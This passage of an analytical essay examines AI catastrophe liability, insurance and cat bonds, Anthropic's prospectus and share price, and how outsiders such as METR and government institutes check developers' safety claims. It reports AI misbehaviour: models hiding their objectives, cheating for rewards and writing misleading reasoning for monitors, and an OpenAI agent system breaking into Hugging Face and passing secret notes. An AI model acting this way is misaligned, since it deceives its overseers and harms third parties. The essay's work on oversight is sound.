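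The $131 billion is roughly what Anthropic had on hand in October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but it is only a rough guide to what the company could pay. Anthropic's sale of shares on the stock market in November raised $119.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Even if all of that money went to Anthropic and it could pay out every dollar of both sums, it would cover only about a quarter of a $1 trillion loss. Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, so victims would have to compete with suppliers for its money.

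The developer might well pay less than it could afford. Victims generally have to prove that the model contributed to the harm, and often that the developer was careless. If criminals used the model, the developer could argue that they alone were to blame. If victims had an even chance of winning, the developer's share in the example would fall from $131 million to $65.5 million. The developer would pay nothing after human extinction, because nobody could sue.

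Developers still have reasons to avoid the rest of the harm. Their managers and staff would suffer in a global catastrophe too, and a much smaller accident could drive away customers or lead to new laws. These incentives don't depend on liability, but they may be weak for harms that fall mostly on people far from the company.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to collect the missing money before a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, when a model causes limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. In a simplified version of the idea, the extra damages for each near miss would be

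D = p × (L − A) / q

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *L* is its cost, *A* is the most that the developer can pay and *q* is the yearly chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit. In the example above, if *q* is 1 in 10, the damages are $8.69 billion. The developer can then expect to pay $869 million a year for near misses, on top of the $131 million for the catastrophe itself, so it faces the full expected cost. Weil would put more of the damages on near misses that the same precautions would have prevented.

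This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If a near miss came to court only once every 500 years, the damages would have to be about $435 billion, more than the developer could pay. The approach could never price a danger that produced no near misses.

American law is also an obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the near miss had caused $10 million of harm, damages of $8.69 billion would be 869 times as much. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil wants them to apply to developers that took reasonable care. Legislation could change some of this, but a judge or jury would still have to estimate *p*. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, since a single one could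 cost them billions.

### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool

Lawmakers could require developers to buy insurance, as drivers must in most countries. Weil suggests combining this requirement with punitive damages. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. American insurers did something similar in the 1890s, when electric wiring was causing fires, by supporting the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which went on to test and certify electrical products.

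The difficulty is deciding how much cover the law should require. If it required enough for a $1 trillion loss, nobody could buy it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that because they think a company shouldn't run a risk that nobody will insure. If the law required a more realistic $10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would add only $10 million to the expected claims, which is 1 percent of the $1 billion expected loss to society.

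Governments have dealt with this problem before by sharing the loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear power station buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion. Owners owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further help.

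The arrangement gives owners a reason to care about safety at each other's reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident, which cost insurers about $71 million, the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. But the limit on liability is also a subsidy, because owners never pay the full expected cost of a very large accident. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), which is many times what the American pool could pay.

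A pool would probably be weaker for AI than for nuclear power, because the United States has more than 90 reactors but only a handful of frontier developers, and one catastrophe could ruin several contributors at once. If ten developers each promised $20 billion, together they could pay a fifth of a $1 trillion loss.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout therefore proposes that the government be the insurer. Developers would have to pay it fees that reflected the danger of their work, and the fees would help fund safety research. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk under a scoring system that rewards honest answers. The plan is attractive because developers would start paying years before anything went wrong, and safer developers would pay less. But the fees would be only as good as the estimates. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the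 AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of panel could change a developer's bill eightfold. A government that wanted its developers to beat China's would also be tempted to keep the fees low.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also bear some of the loss. Buyers of a catastrophe bond lend money at a high rate of interest, and a trust holds it. If a specified disaster happens, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude, they lose some or all of the money, and the trust pays it to the insurer or government that arranged the bond. This market is worth more than $50 billion and mostly covers storms and earthquakes. Daniel Reti and Weil have proposed using such bonds for frontier AI.

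A bond whose investors lose everything in a disaster would put a public price on the danger. If investors demand 6 percentage points more interest than safe government debt pays, they presumably think the yearly chance of a disaster is below 6 percent, because part of the extra interest is their reward for taking the risk. If the extra interest rose to 9 points after a bad test result, anyone could see that investors had become more worried.

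The issuer of a catastrophe bond for AI would have to define the disaster that triggers a payout. Seismologists can measure an earthquake within minutes, but it could take years to establish whether an AI model had caused a power cut or an epidemic. A bond that paid out whenever losses passed a set total would avoid the need to establish the cause, but it would cover disasters unrelated to AI. Investors would also have no better data than insurers do.

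Bond prices cannot reflect the risk of human extinction. An investor who expects either to be repaid or to die along with everyone else has no reason to demand extra interest for the second possibility, because the money would then be useless.

### How much it would be worth paying

Economists can estimate what safety is worth even when no market sets a price for it. They often use the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people pay to avoid small risks of death or from the extra wages workers want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies use slightly higher figures.

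In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much avoiding the danger is worth by putting a dollar value on each life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger could arrive at any time in the next 10 or 20 years, spreading the payment over that period gives 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His full model also allows for the possibility that much of the spending achieves nothing. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year can be justified even if the welfare of future generations is ignored.

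How much to spend on safety depends heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe. In a simplified, hypothetical example, each person earns $90,000 a year and faces some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe that year. Each 1 percent of income ($900) spent on safety removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of the first $900 spent | Spending that pays for itself |
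|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $500 | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | 1 to 2 percent of income |
| 1 in 500 | $2,000 | 8 percent of income |

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, spending $900 lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000. Spending a second $900 removes a tenth of the smaller risk that remains, and only just breaks even. A fourfold difference in the probability is enough to raise the amount worth spending from nothing to 8 percent of income, and published estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than fourfold.

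The effect of the spending is a guess too, and using the value of a statistical life at all is questionable. That value is estimated from small risks to individuals, who know that their families and everyone else would live on if they died. Extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations, so an estimate that leaves them out is probably too low for anyone who cares about them. Still, a calculation like Jones's includes the harm to the public, which insurance and liability mostly leave out.

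### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus that tells investors what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. In it, the company acknowledged that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff share this worry, as Nolan reported. Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned.

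Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. It also doubted whether insurers had the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also warned that it might delay or cancel a release if a model needed more testing, which could weaken its position against competitors.

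The section on risks takes up about 94 pages of a filing that Nolan puts at roughly 300 pages. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, puts the section at 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the filing. The section's length is a poor measure of the danger to humanity, because those pages also cover competition, lawsuits, politics and everything else that might hurt the company.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, so that it can claim a great mission and still look like a normal company. He also notes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, the process that worries Hubinger most. Hubinger's public warning was blunter and included a probability, while the passages reporters quoted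 from the prospectus include no probability or sum of money. Even so, few companies have ever told investors that their industry might threaten humanity.

Chakravorti objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic describes harms only as possible costs to itself. The State of AI, an online publication, had predicted something similar before the filing, because securities law assumes that the worst outcome for an investor is losing money. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. His legal argument is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, as it explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects.

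To show what such a statement could include, Chakravorti points to a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its cases include people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing text. Neither example involves Anthropic's models, and a register drawn from documented harms would be little help in assessing unprecedented ones. But he is right that the prospectus leaves a gap. He found that it mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and the loss of human skills not at all, although both could harm the public considerably without Anthropic losing any money.

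Disclosing dangers also protects the company, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important fact. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include any danger they can think of. American law gives companies some protection when their forecasts turn out to be wrong, but the statutory protection does not cover a first sale of shares, which makes explicit warnings more valuable. So a sentence about extinction in a prospectus is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks extinction is. The same sentence could hurt Anthropic in other lawsuits, since victims could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger. Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

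### What the share price shows

A share price reflects what investors expect to gain or lose themselves. In a common textbook formula, the value of a company is

value = next year's profit / (r − g + h)

where *r* is the return investors require, *g* is the growth rate of profits and *h* is the yearly chance that a catastrophe wipes the company out. Suppose *r* is 4 percentage points higher than *g*. If news doubled *h* from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the share price should fall by about 2.4 percent. It would fall by the same amount whether the catastrophe cost other people nothing or $1 trillion. The news might also come from a test showing that a model is more capable than investors thought, in which case they could raise their forecast of profits and the price could go up.

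Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, November 19, 2026 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The later prices in this table come mainly from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and Al Bayan's *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

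| Date | News at the time | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Investors sell AI stocks generally | Down more than 10% during the day |
| Following week | Technology stocks remain weak | Low of $73.85 |
| November 30 | Debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and slowing some AI development | Up 15.9% to $106.45 |
| December 3 | Concern about AI and cryptography | Up 8.3% |
| December 4 | No single cause reported | Up 4.1% to $126 |
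| December 7 | Amodei discusses a global pause, and AI stocks fall | Down about 7% during the day |

The stock's fall on December 7 may not have been a response to danger. It came after Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier AI development only if it was global, verifiable and included China, as Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. But other AI stocks were also falling, amid worries about high valuations and the cost of data centres. Al Bayan also mentions that early shareholders would be free to sell about 303 million more shares on December 15, which could push the price down. And a 7 percent move was not unusual for this stock, which had risen by more than that on two of the previous five trading days.

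Investors may also have been reacting to the prospect of restrictions on AI, which would reduce profits whether or not AI is dangerous. AI stocks had already fallen in September after Amodei called for slower development, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). But Anthropic's shares rose by more than a third in the week of November 30, when it announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. Perhaps investors thought a two-week delay was trivial, or they cared more about other news.

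The cryptography news on December 3 is closer to a test of how the market responds to danger itself. American agencies said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares reached $123.18 that day. Investors could have been relieved by the statement, impressed by what AI could do, or reacting to something else.

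To isolate the effect of danger news, researchers would need to compare Anthropic's shares with other AI stocks in the minutes or hours around many separate announcements. Less than three weeks of trading includes too few announcements for that, and daily price swings would hide an effect of 2 or 3 percent.

Interest rates might be a better measure of fear of extinction. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand a higher return. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save. High interest rates could therefore reflect fear of AI, optimism about it, or heavy government borrowing.

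## What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check what a released model can do by testing it. They can check much less of what a developer writes about its unreleased models and its safeguards, and usually have to trust the company or someone it has given access. Investors and insurers mostly rely on the same disclosures, so their prices don't provide an independent check.

This table starts with the evidence that depends most on the developer.

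| Evidence | What the developer controls | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | The tests, the text and the timing | What the company says it tested and found | Whether it left something out |
| Redacted risk reports | The argument and the deletions | Whether the visible argument holds together | Whether the hidden evidence supports it |
| External reviews with private access | Which records reviewers see and may quote | Whether the evidence persuades an informed outsider | Anything the company did not record or share |
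| Government tests | Usually access and time before release | That a model has certain abilities or weak safeguards | That it has no others |
| Independent tests of released models | The version on sale and its filters | What that version can do at least | What unreleased models can do |
| Staff accounts | Contracts and shares that discourage talking | That insiders are worried, and about what | How many are worried, or whether they are right |
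| Incidents | Little, once a victim has noticed | That a kind of failure can happen | How often it happens |

### Reading the companies' own documents

Outsiders can compare a company's system card with its other public statements. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that none of the staff it had surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold for automated research. The model's system card had already disclosed that five of them first answered differently, so anyone who read both documents could see that the report had omitted this.

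Readers can also see when a threshold changes. As Constantin reported, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report accepted that Anthropic's models might give significant help, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. Outsiders can judge whether the new wording is sensible, but they cannot tell how close the models are to meeting the threshold.

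Redactions make a report harder to judge. Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text from its sabotage report on Opus 4.6: the text might help people misuse the model, or it was so commercially sensitive that the benefit to the public did not justify publishing it. Both are reasonable grounds, but Anthropic decides how much the public would benefit, and readers can't tell whether a deleted passage contains dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result.

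A company may have had a chance to edit even the outside assessments in its system card. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could also run its own tests for ten business days. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Such an assessment is more informative than a company's own summary, but less independent than the phrase "external evaluation" suggests.

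### Grading the policies

Other outsiders grade the policies behind these documents. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in other dangerous industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on risk or said at what level of capability they would pause development.

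SaferAI also develops quantitative risk models, which may explain why its criteria favour numbers. A company that deliberately avoids such numbers because it thinks they are unreliable would lose marks. But even the companies' best practices combined earned only about half the marks, so one company's objection to one criterion doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, grades AI companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got Ds, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company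 scored above a D on existential safety.

Both gradings predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026. They also depend mostly on what companies publish or tell the graders, so a company can improve its marks by writing a better document. They are useful for comparing promises, but neither would have revealed the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its contractors.

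### METR's review of the February report

A reviewer with private access can check the quality of the evidence behind a grade. Anthropic let METR do this for the automated research section of its February Risk Report, which had graded the danger "very low". METR described the result in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

On March 6, Anthropic gave METR a private supplement containing its internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster research, and the questions from its staff survey. METR also drew on an earlier review of the sabotage report. For that review, it had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

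METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the "very low" grade because of its own tests, and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a field of research.

Most of the objections concern the survey. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 in 1,000. METR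 suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent.

The survey's wording may also have led staff to report less danger. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and introduced the key question as one about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then contacted the five people whose answers implied more danger, but not those whose answers implied less. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

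METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower.

Two further objections would apply even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, such as biology, without justifying that assumption. It also treated full automation as the point where danger begins. METR replied that AI could run all the experiments and speed up progress enormously while people still chose the research direction.

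METR's private access mattered most for a small detail. Anthropic had written that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but its correspondence with METR showed that one of the five whose answers had changed never directly answered the question. The correct result was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one missing. Readers could learn about the five changed answers from the system card, but they could not have learned about the missing one from any public document.

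Anthropic responded by giving METR more information, which METR found meaningful but not enough without outside evidence. METR also expected the company to correct the survey result and add the word "modest" to its account of the question. On May 8, METR published its original review alongside a version that assumed these changes. The changes would fix the report's description of the survey, but METR kept its larger complaints about the evidence in both versions.

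Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. The publication of such a critical review is good evidence that METR could speak freely in this case.

### The review of the August report

The August report also received outside review, but only after more than two months. When Constantin wrote about it, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside audit but had not done so. METR later reviewed two of the report's sections, but not those on chemical and biological weapons.

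In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, and again did neither. Such a review can reveal gaps in an argument, but not any evidence the company omitted from the internal version.

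METR went much further in checking automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and included some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models but saw their test scores and training records.

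This access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public. In the public report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. It also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence was not false. But METR pointed out that "about two" would have told readers more, particularly since a doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold.

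Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public can see part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included.

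The rest of the evidence is mostly hidden. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A reader who gives more weight to the 1.4 may reasonably think METR's estimate is too high, but can't examine the evidence that persuaded METR otherwise. METR's staff also word the result differently. In its formal review, METR called it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment that the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

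### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release. The British government founded its institute in 2023 but gave it no legal power to demand a model. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which METR and most university researchers lack, and they can privately warn ministers about a result too dangerous to publish.

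Their tests have found faults. In 2025, CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. That December, the British institute reported that it had got around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The safeguards against biological misuse had improved, though. Experts needed about 10 minutes to get around them in one model and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

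A government test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, especially if it was short. When the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Suppose a skilled team needs 100 hours on average to find a flaw in a safeguard, and is equally likely to find it in any hour. With only 40 hours, the team would miss it about two times in three. The American executive order's vetting period of up to 30 days should help when developers agree to it.

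The public usually sees little of this work. The British institute did not name the two models in its comparison, so outsiders could not tell which company deserved the credit. In 2025, CAISI published detailed evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, whose weights anyone can download. For American models, readers have more often had only a short summary, sometimes in the developer's own system card. There may be good security reasons for this, but the public then has to trust the government as well as the company.

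### Testing the models on sale

Once a model is on sale, researchers can test it without asking the developer, and others can repeat the test. Such tests are the best public check on claims about capability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that public models complete half the time. The best models reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

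Outside testing is getting harder because testers are running out of difficult tasks. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its own hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the model did well enough that harder tasks would have been needed. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on what it had seen of earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

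Tests of public models also don't directly measure the better models that a company is already using. METR used the date when each Anthropic model became available to most of the company's staff, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful facts in the assessment. Someone who watches only product launches will learn of a capability too late, or miss it if the company never releases the model.

### What staff say

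Employees know about the unreleased models, and some have talked about them. Mills reported in Axios on November 24 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some of the sources think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

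The sources explained that models trained by trial and error get better at earning rewards by cheating. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, or no longer understood how serious the danger was.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that staff are worried.

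The article draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but it can't show what share of staff agree. The two companies employ thousands of people, worried employees are more likely to call a reporter, and some of the sources may not be employees. However, many staff own shares in these companies and could lose money if a release were delayed, which makes their doubts more credible than the same doubts from a competitor.

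The accounts are most useful as a guide to what to investigate. Newspaper readers can't check for themselves how common the worry is or whether the models disguise their reasoning. An anonymous survey could establish how common the worry is if it offered better answer options than Anthropic's did, and an evaluator with access to the models could check whether they disguise their reasoning.

### The Hugging Face breach

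An incident can reveal a failure that no company chose to disclose. The clearest case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which the public first heard about from the victim.

On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of its internal databases and obtained service credentials. The company could describe tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported, but it did not know which model was behind them. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had come from models it was testing, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

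On July 24, Reuters reported that, according to its sources, OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face for a week (cited in Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*). On August 5, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the origins of the breach went back months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). In late August, OpenAI published a technical report that attributed most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards (Underhill, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*).

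Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents had reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code. The company found no sign that the agents had altered the software it shipped. Dubach points out that this does not prove they were unable to, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they had gained the ability to change private code.

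The breach showed that a frontier model could attack another company's systems without being told to. It also exposed a weakness in checks that begin when a model is released, because the main model involved was internal. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion and disclosed it, outsiders might have learned of it much later, or never.

Anthropic searched its own records and found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, tests and period those runs covered, or whether there had been other incidents. Without those answers, outsiders can't apply the rate to other models or be sure that three is the right count.

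The explanation also depends partly on the developer. OpenAI (2026) concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. This may be true, but only people with access to the safeguards and the agents' records could test it. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

### When secrecy is justified

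Developers have three main reasons for withholding evidence, and the strongest is the risk of misuse. A full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of which requests got past a filter, could help an attacker more than other readers.

Security is a good reason to limit the number of people who see sensitive files, and evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. This risk is a reason to choose evaluators carefully and have them work on the company's own machines, but not a reason to let them see less than an ordinary employee does.

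Redactions that protect trade secrets are the hardest to judge. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged on X that this made METR's work harder to check, in a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press. His reason for the redactions is partly about safety, since anyone who fears a race should not want the leader's methods shared with everyone else. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same reason, and outsiders can't distinguish the two motives by reading the redacted pages.

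Because of this secrecy, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. METR is careful, but it can be wrong, and no other group can check its conclusions against the same evidence. It also depends on the companies' goodwill for its next assignment, even when they don't pay it. Extensive redaction can be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it private information, and METR stated that they had held back nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

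### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for months or permanently, with much the same access as its staff. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further. Since the late 1970s, it has kept its own inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can observe work unannounced at any time.

In AI, embedded evaluators would help mainly by seeing things that a company does not know it should report. An evaluator who routinely checked where the biological-weapons filters were on might have caught the gap in Anthropic's contractor chats much sooner. One with access to OpenAI's test records might have noticed the agents' behaviour before Hugging Face did. Embedded evaluators could also assess a model when staff begin to use it, rather than two or three months after a report on it comes out.

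A model able to deceive its developer could probably deceive an outside inspector as well. Inspectors who share an office with a company's staff may also come to share its assumptions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant for this reason. An evaluator is in an even weaker position if the company can send them home after a bad report.

Control over access and publication would therefore matter a great deal. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for METR's future work, after Anthropic announced deeper access for independent evaluators. In the automated-research assessment, METR already had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence METR could publish. A government body or a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and say whether it agreed, without revealing secrets to competitors. Mowshowitz supports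 the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Redactions made for commercial reasons could also expire after a year or so. By then, several newer models would probably have made the details less valuable to a rival, and outsiders could check whether METR had interpreted those details correctly.

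## Were the models withheld as too dangerous as dangerous as claimed?

A developer that withholds a model as too dangerous is in effect predicting harm, and outsiders can compare that prediction with later events even if they can't test the model. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 turned out to be mostly premature. In April 2026 Anthropic was largely right about what Claude Mythos Preview could do, although many of the software flaws the model found were less serious than it had rated them. Nobody knows how much harm an immediate public release of Mythos would have done, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn doesn't show how much.

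| Model | Who could use it at first | Developer's stated reason | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenAI and a few partners | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Everyone, after nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | A similar model with filters, after nine weeks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | It refuses fewer security requests | Standard GPT-5.5 was already on sale |
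| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | A government request, and uncertainty about misuse | Planned within weeks |

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines, though The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributes it to the company.

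OpenAI then released the model in stages, from a version with 124 million weights in February to the full 1.5 billion in November, and watched for misuse. In its follow-up reports, OpenAI described evidence that the model could do some of what the company had feared. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

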